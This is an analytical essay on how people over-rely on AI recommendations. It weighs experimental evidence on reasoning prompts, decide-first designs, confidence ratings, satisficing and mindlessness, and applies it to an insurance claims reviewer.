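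- The "what if" group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question.
- The control group clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers counted a participant as overreliant on a task if, in their feedback, they accepted a plan or draft that contained an error.

Overreliance was lowest in the "assumptions" group and highest in the "what if" group, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Answering both kinds of question did not significantly reduce overreliance either. The experiment is therefore evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking about hypothetical failures, but weaker evidence that it is better than asking nothing.

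An appendix contradicts the main results, in which the "assumptions" group was the most accurate and accuracy was lower on tasks with errors. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the appendix reports the lowest accuracy for the "assumptions" group, at 33 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the control group. It also reports higher accuracy on tasks with errors. Since both patterns are reversed, the analysts may have accidentally coded wrong answers as right ones. In that case, 33 per cent would be an error rate and the appendix would support the assumptions question, but only Ghosh and colleagues could confirm this.

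They also state that users found the "what if" questions more helpful even though these worked less well. The ratings support this only weakly, because participants rated the combination of both questions most helpful and the difference between the two single questions was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each kind, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred "what if". One interviewee said that the "what if" question interrupted their train of thought.

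The "assumptions" group had to examine only one step of each plan but examined several on average, which counts against the expectation that people will do the minimum. However, the researchers had offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, so the group had some reason to make an effort. A claims reviewer who earns nothing extra for a second answer may stop at the first.

A tool can also make people think by withholding some of the AI's reasoning and leaving them to work it out. De Jong and colleagues published a paper on these partial explanations in 2025, and Ghosh and colleagues count them among the designs that have reduced overreliance. For the ceiling claim, the tool might point to the brown rings in the photographs without stating that they suggest a gradual leak. The reviewer would be left to make that connection herself, and might notice that the plumber's report suggests otherwise.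 She could also skip this step and click "agree", because a partial explanation doesn't require her to enter anything.

### Deciding first, asking for advice or waiting

Researchers borrowed cognitive forcing functions from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who might settle on a diagnosis too quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of these functions with AI advice. None of its designs asked users for a written reason. Nor did any ask them to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the study as requiring this.

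The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on nine of every 12 questions. In one forcing design, participants decided before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another they had to click to see the advice, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation at once, or had no AI. These are the results for finding the ingredient to remove:

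| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. They also gained almost nothing in overall performance. If we treat the figures as simple averages, people who saw the advice at once were right about 72 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 67 per cent of the time for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs apparently also made people doubt some good advice.

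The reduction in overreliance also depended on the measure. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, participants followed wrong advice 30 per cent of the time without forcing and 26 per cent with it, a difference that was not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking that Krosnick treats as part of motivation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent among people who scored high, but the reduction from 50 to 37 per cent among those who scored low was not significant. This fits satisficing theory, since people who dislike thinking should be the most likely to click past a prompt without thinking about it.

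The evidence for that difference is weak, though. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another does not show that the groups differ. The reductions were 20 and 13 points, and the margins of error are wide enough that the seven-point gap could easily be chance. Both groups improved significantly at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8 to 29 per cent in one group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the other.

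People with a low need for cognition also followed wrong advice less often to begin with, but they more often gave a different wrong answer. An insurer that measured only how often reviewers followed bad recommendations would mistake this pattern for better judgment.

More recent experiments have found no overall benefit from some of these designs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people could request its advice on some pairs and saw it automatically on others. They requested it on about 27 per cent of the pairs where they had the choice, and were no more accurate overall. They followed the advice more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically.

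In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score showing how similar the faces were. This did not improve overall accuracy either. People seemed to request the score when they already doubted the AI, and they then rejected more of its correct answers.

The third experiment, with 86 people, tested a version of deciding first. Participants gave their own answer, and the advice appeared only if the AI disagreed. The published percentages imply these mistakes for every 1,000 decisions, of which the AI would get 925 right and 75 wrong:

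| | Advice shown at once | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the AI was right | 56 | 40 |
| Mistakes when the AI was wrong | 21 | 28 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total mistakes was not significant, but deciding first made people significantly worse on the pairs that the AI got wrong. On about 26 per cent of these pairs, their initial answer was the same as the AI's, so they saw no disagreement to prompt a second look. On another 12 per cent, they started with the right answer and changed it after seeing the AI's.

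A claims tool that interrupts the reviewer only when she disagrees with it would likewise miss the errors they share. If both mistake a burst joint for a slow leak, she can deny the claim without being interrupted. The insurer could reduce this risk by also interrupting her on a few randomly chosen decisions where she and the tool agree.

### Confidence ratings before and after advice

A required confidence rating is quicker to enter than a written reason, but some evidence suggests that people don't fill it in mechanically, at least when they rate themselves before seeing the AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered a question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. They then adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time if their rating was 1, and 35.9 per cent if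 it was 5.

Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. The odds were about 4.5 to 1 at the lowest rating, so a four-point increase reduces them to about 0.5 to 1. That is a 34 per cent chance of adopting the answer, close to the reported rate at the highest rating. Ratings entered at random would not predict people's behaviour in this way.

The pattern doesn't show that asking for a rating changed what anyone did, because a person who feels sure of her answer would probably keep it even if no one asked her to rate her confidence. It also doesn't show that the confident people were right to keep their answers.

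Ratings given with AI advice can be much less informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7, with or without explanations of the AI's advice. These are the average ratings:

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 5.80 | 5.81 | 5.86 |
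| AI advice incorrect | 5.76 | 5.59 | 5.70 |
| AI certainty high | 5.87 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| AI certainty low | 5.68 | 5.52 | 5.68 |

People were significantly less confident when the advice was wrong, but by only 0.04 to 0.22 points. The AI's certainty accounted for about 12 per cent of the relevant variation in their ratings, compared with about 3 per cent for its correctness. If the insurance reviewer's ratings followed the same pattern, they would partly repeat information the tool already had, and sending files rated 3 or lower to a second reader would probably catch few of the tool's mistakes.

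These averages do not show that people entered numbers without thinking. The straightlining measures used for surveys could identify people who repeatedly entered the same number, but they require each person's individual ratings.

Seeing advice can change how confident people feel. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) compared confidence ratings from before and after a planning task. In the study that controlled who saw the AI's advice, people who saw it gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI than people who didn't. People who relied more on the advice had larger increases, whatever their initial confidence. A quarter of the plans written after seeing advice were more than 80 per cent similar to the AI's output, compared with 1 per cent of the plans written without it.

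Some of those people may have become more confident because the AI gave them a good plan. But an earlier study in the same paper found that self-confidence rose more among people who had declined the advice, so the effect may depend on whether people choose to see the advice. Either way, a rating that the reviewer enters after seeing a recommendation may partly measure how reassuring she found it.

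An insurer might therefore prefer to ask for the rating first. The reviewer would then have to reach her own decision before she could rate it, so any improvement might come from deciding first, with the rating adding nothing. To test this, the insurer could have all its reviewers decide before seeing the tool's recommendation, require a rating from a random half, and compare how many planted errors each half caught.

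### The eighth reason and the thousandth

Each student in Tao and colleagues' experiment wrote eight reasons. The insurance reviewer writes that many in about the first hour of her first day, and she will have written 1,200 after 20 working days. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment reviewed five plans in a session of about an hour, and those in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes in total. People in the face-matching experiments made up to 160 decisions each but did not have to write reasons. None of these experiments tested whether a prompt still works after weeks of daily use.

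Tao and colleagues hope that repeated justification will make critical evaluation a habit. The satisficing model predicts that students will instead get into the habit of typing "worth adding". Both could happen to different people, and a student who writes "worth adding" on every suggestion in the first session has less room to reduce their effort than one who starts by checking the references.

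An insurer could track both the decisions and the reasons over time. Suppose it has 40 reviewers, requires reasons from a random 20, and gives each reviewer three deliberately wrong recommendations a week. In four weeks, each group would see 240 of these. If the effect began at the 24 points that Tao and colleagues found and had vanished by the third month, the insurer could detect the change fairly easily. If the effect had only halved, the change would be barely distinguishable from chance, and the insurer would need more reviewers or a longer test.

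## Where the survey model fits reasoning prompts and where it fails

Applying the survey model to AI prompts is mostly an inference. Tao and colleagues, for example, attribute students' uncritical acceptance of AI suggestions to a readiness to defer to machines and a preference for fast judgments, without mentioning satisficing. How far the model applies depends on how closely the insurance reviewer's situation resembles a survey respondent's.

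### The two situations compared

The last column of this table lists predictions, not findings, about whether each difference makes the reviewer satisfice more or less than someone answering an opinion question.

| | Survey respondent | Insurance reviewer | Effect on satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Searches her own memory | Has to read documents that may conflict | More |
| Ability | Often new to the topic | Trained and practised | Less, except on unfamiliar claims |
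| Motivation | Can usually refuse or quit | Works for pay and can't skip a field | Less on the decision, perhaps more on the text |
| Right answer | None, for an opinion | Exists, though she may never learn it | Less where mistakes come to light |
| Answer to copy | Rarely available | On every screen | More |
| Liability | None | Her name is on the decision | Less on the decision, but vaguer text |
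| Repetition | Once, or a few times a year | 60 times a day for months | More |

How hard a reasoning prompt is to answer depends partly on what the reviewer has already done. If she has worked out that a joint burst, she only has to write that down. If she has copied the recommendation, she would have to analyse the file from the beginning to give a real reason, so writing filler saves her more work the less she has thought about the file.

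Her training should help her, but this advantage may shrink. Tao and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which people who keep deferring to AI get less practice judging its output, which makes deferring more attractive.

Motivation is harder to compare because the reviewer has two tasks, deciding the claim and explaining the decision. She may care a great deal about the family with the ruined ceiling but not about the text box. In Krosnick's formula, with all the weights at 1, a difficulty of 4 and an ability of 5, a motivation of 8 for deciding gives a ratio of 4 / (5 × 8) = 0.1. A motivation of 1 for explaining gives 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8. She can therefore optimize the decision and satisfice on the text for the same file.

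Having a right answer to find should make her more careful, but only if she hears about her mistakes. A family may appeal if she wrongly denies its claim, but a family she wrongly pays has no reason to complain. She could therefore learn to be careful about denials and stay careless about payments for years.

When the tool shows its answer, copying that answer can be good enough. If the tool is right on 95 per cent of files, a reviewer who copies its answers on 60 files will get about 57 right with almost no effort. If she aims to be right nine times out of ten, copying meets her standard, so by Simon's account of satisficing she can stop looking for a better answer.

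Copying also undermines an assumption survey researchers can usually make, that more effort produces a better answer. If the reviewer would be right on only 90 per cent of files when working alone, she would make six mistakes a day instead of three by ignoring the tool. Extra effort helps only if it lets her pick out the three bad recommendations without rejecting too many good ones.

Liability may make a claims reviewer decide more carefully and write less openly. If a family sues, its lawyer could present a note such as "burst joint, though the brown rings suggest earlier damp" as an admission of doubt, so "reviewed in line with policy terms" is safer. That entry looks like filler even if she thought hard about both the claim and the wording. To distinguish caution from laziness, the insurer could ask some reviewers to explain their decisions aloud to a trainer who keeps no record. If their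 spoken reasons are specific and their written ones vague, caution is the better explanation.

### A poor text with a better decision

Roberts and colleagues report that survey methodologists define measurement error as the gap between an ideal measurement and the response a researcher gets. This definition suits surveys because the response is what the researcher wants. A pollster who collects careless answers about nuclear power has failed, regardless of what the respondents later think about it.

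A reasoning prompt is meant to improve a decision, and the text is a means to that end. If the reviewer types "ok" after the box has made her check the plumber's report, the prompt has worked. (The text becomes a product too if the insurer wants it for other purposes, such as defending a decision in court or finding faults in the tool.)

An insurer that introduces a text box could therefore see any of four results:

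| | Decisions improve | Decisions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Good text | The prompt made reviewers think, and they recorded their thinking | Reviewers decided first and composed a reason afterwards, or were already careful |
| Poor text | Reviewers thought more but wrote little, or simply became warier | Reviewers satisficed on both tasks, or were already careful and treated the box as paperwork |

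If the insurer judged the prompt by what people write in response, it would mistakenly keep a prompt that produces well-written justifications for the same decisions as before, and abandon one that improves decisions but fills the records with "ok".

If the prompt doesn't change reviewers' decisions, the insurer needs to know how accurate those decisions were without it. If reviewers already caught nearly all the tool's errors, there was little to improve, and the insurer can remove the prompt. If they missed most of the errors, the prompt failed, and the insurer might try asking for the reason before showing the recommendation. A prompt could also make decisions worse, for example by taking time away from reading the file.

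The insurer cannot tell where an individual entry belongs in the table. "Improve" means that the reviewer decided better than they would have without the prompt, which nobody can observe for one claim. The insurer can detect improvement only by comparing groups, and group averages can hide how the prompt affected reviewers who wrote poor reasons.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, requiring reasons reduced the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 per cent, even though many of the reasons were poor. The students who wrote better reasons could account for the whole reduction, so writing poor reasons may not have helped. In an extreme case, 60 per cent of the reasons could have been poor, with the students who wrote them still accepting 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions and the other students accepting only 5 per cent. The average would then be 41 per cent (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 5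 = 41).

Good reasons alone could not explain the improvement if more than about 63 per cent of the reasons were poor, because the decisions with poor reasons would by themselves push the average above 41 (0.63 × 65 ≈ 41). At least some of those decisions would also have to have improved. This assumes that the students who wrote poor reasons would otherwise have accepted flawed suggestions at the average rate. Researchers who publish the share of poor reasons could use the same calculation to check their own results.

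Better decisions about which suggestions to accept are only a means to a better proposal. Tao and colleagues did not assess whether the students' revised proposals were any better, and a student who refuses four flawed suggestions can still hand in a weak proposal.

### Mindlessness

Satisficing is only one reason people write poor answers. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes behaviour that looks thoughtful but follows a script learned in similar situations, so the person doesn't process new information. On this account, the reviewer types "agree with assessment" out of habit when the box appears, without considering whether the claim is worth more effort.

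They tested the idea on 120 people about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter asked to go first, giving no reason, an empty reason or a real one. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the numbers of people who agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
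| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request until agreeing becomes inconvenient enough to make them think.

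The numbers are small for such a broad conclusion. The empty reason's advantage over no reason amounts to five people. An experimenter who knew the hypotheses ran about half the sessions, and the real reason's advantage for large favours was not quite statistically significant. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found 1,514 citations of the experiment, some of them uncritical, and asked whether anyone had replicated it.

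*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984), which the post identified as a partial replication, reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave. If people noticed only that they had heard a reason, the kind of reason should not have affected compliance.

Langer and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a required prompt, because it involved filling in a form. They mailed a pointless questionnaire, with questions such as whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable, to 40 physicians and 40 other people in Manhattan. Some cover letters took a form the researchers considered usual (a signed request or an unsigned demand), while others took an unusual one. Physicians returned 11 of 20 questionnaires that came with a usual letter and 6 of 19 that came with an unusual one.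 The other people returned 4 of 20 and 7 of 19, respectively.

Langer and colleagues expected the letter's form to matter only to physicians, who receive more written requests. The results roughly fit this prediction and suggest that busy professionals may fill in a form partly because it looks like the forms they usually get. But returning a pointless questionnaire doesn't show that someone answered it thoughtlessly, since a physician may have had firm views about the subway.

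Satisficing could also explain the results at the copying machine. Letting someone copy five pages is such a small favor that the reason given is hardly worth examining, and a person could decide this deliberately. Vannette and Krosnick compared satisficing with mindlessness in a 2014 chapter of *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Mindfulness*.

Changing the form's appearance could help distinguish mindlessness from saving effort. Langer and colleagues expected people to start thinking when a message has an unfamiliar structure. If the insurer moves the text box and rewords its label, the reviewer's work and motivation stay the same. If she goes back to writing specific reasons for a few days and then gradually stops, that would suggest mindlessness. If the new layout makes no difference, she is more likely to be saving effort.

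In the copying-machine experiment, the people who seemed mindless heard a reason, whereas the reviewer has to give one. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how she reads the tool's explanations. "Deny, because the claim does not meet the conditions for payment" is as empty as "because I have to make copies". If reviewers followed recommendations equally often whether the explanation was empty or real, and less often when there was none, their behaviour would match the experiment's result for small favours. A hurried supervisor could likewise accept an empty reason from a reviewer.

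### Resentment, ignorance and expertise

A reviewer who resents the required reasoning box may show reactance by writing something useless to resist it. One sign of reactance is effort that gets her nothing except the satisfaction of protesting. For example, "Anyone who can read a plumber's report can see why" takes longer to type than "ok", so a reviewer who only wanted to finish would not write it.

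Making the box optional should also distinguish the two accounts. Someone who satisfices will leave it blank on many files, so the total number of useful reasons should stay the same or fall. If she was withholding reasons she could easily have given because she resented being required to give them, the total should rise.

Someone who is trying hard can still write a poor text because they lack knowledge. Few of the students in Tao and colleagues' study recognised that the theory was invented, but those who rejected the illogical conclusion usually identified its fault, which they could do by reading it carefully. Some of those who rejected the theory because it contradicted their argument had thought about it, but apparently mistakenly believed that a proposal shouldn't contain counterarguments.

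Effort could still explain part of this difference, because looking up a theory takes longer than spotting a contradiction. A better test would give some students a short summary of the relevant theories and offer others a reward for correct decisions. If students don't know the theories, the summary should help and the reward should do little. The reward should help more if they are satisficing, because it gives them a reason to look the theories up.

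Tao and colleagues worry that this kind of prompt mainly helps people who already know enough to use it, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else. They could not test this because their study was anonymous and did not measure what students knew beforehand. An insurer could measure whether the text box improves experienced reviewers' decisions more than new reviewers' decisions.

Expertise has the opposite effect and can shorten the text, because an expert may need only two words. In the experiment, one student rejected the irrelevant data source, explaining that a national dataset would be excessive for a short proposal. Others just wrote "I don't need it", and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether they had reasoned the same way.

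To help distinguish expertise from satisficing, the insurer should compare the accuracy of each reviewer's short entries with that of her own longer ones, on files of similar difficulty. If her error rate is no higher on the short entries, her brevity is probably harmless. Comparing different reviewers can hide satisficing. Suppose an expert averages 5 words and is wrong on 2 per cent of files, while a novice averages 20 words and is wrong on 8 per cent. Across the two of them, short reasons go with good decisions, but the expert may still make most of her mistakes on the files where she writes only one word.

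### Whether writing produces the thought

In the satisficing model, reviewers do or skip the thinking before they write. Supporters of self-explanation expect the writing itself to produce the thinking. Tao and colleagues cite research in which explaining their reasoning helped learners connect new information with what they already knew.

There is less evidence from people who use AI over a long period. Tao and colleagues describe a Saudi writing course in which students kept a log of their AI use, with reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions. The students' writing became more fluent, and they reported better critical thinking. But the course also taught them a structured way of working with AI, so the improvements may not have come from the log.

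The insurer's software could record when reviewers change their answers while writing a reason, which would be a direct sign of self-explanation. For example, a reviewer might click "agree", type "gradual leak because", stop, open the plumber's report and change her answer to "disagree". A reviewer who only wanted to fill the box would have no reason to do this. If such reversals are common and usually correct, the box is making reviewers think, even when their final entries are short.

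But the interruption alone might have made her stop, whatever the box asked for. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, argues that the benefit of interrupting people shows how much they can gain from paying attention. Researchers can then use that benefit as a baseline for more elaborate designs. She adds that the harder cases are probably the ones where people reason deliberately but from beliefs that mislead them, as some of the students did.

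Tao and colleagues suggest a control group that spends the same time writing something that doesn't evaluate the suggestion. With a group that is merely interrupted, this would give the insurer four groups of reviewers. The figures below are invented and show how many of 100 wrong recommendations each group would accept, depending on what helps:

| What helps | No prompt | One extra click | An unrelated sentence | A written reason |
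|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any interruption | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Slowing down | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Explaining the decision | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Reviewers would produce the result in the last row if they satisficed by filling every box without thinking, but also if they didn't know enough to spot the errors. The insurer could tell these explanations apart by training half of each group to recognise a sudden leak.

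Asking for a reason may also make reviewers suspect that the recommendation is wrong, while asking for an unrelated sentence does not. The insurer could reduce this difference by telling all four groups in advance how often the tool makes mistakes. If the groups then accepted 60, 52, 52 and 45 wrong recommendations, interruption would account for eight of the 15 wrong acceptances that the written reason prevented, and explaining the decision would account for the other seven. The insurer could prevent those eight by requiring only a single click, which would save reviewers most of the 45 minutes a day they spend typing.
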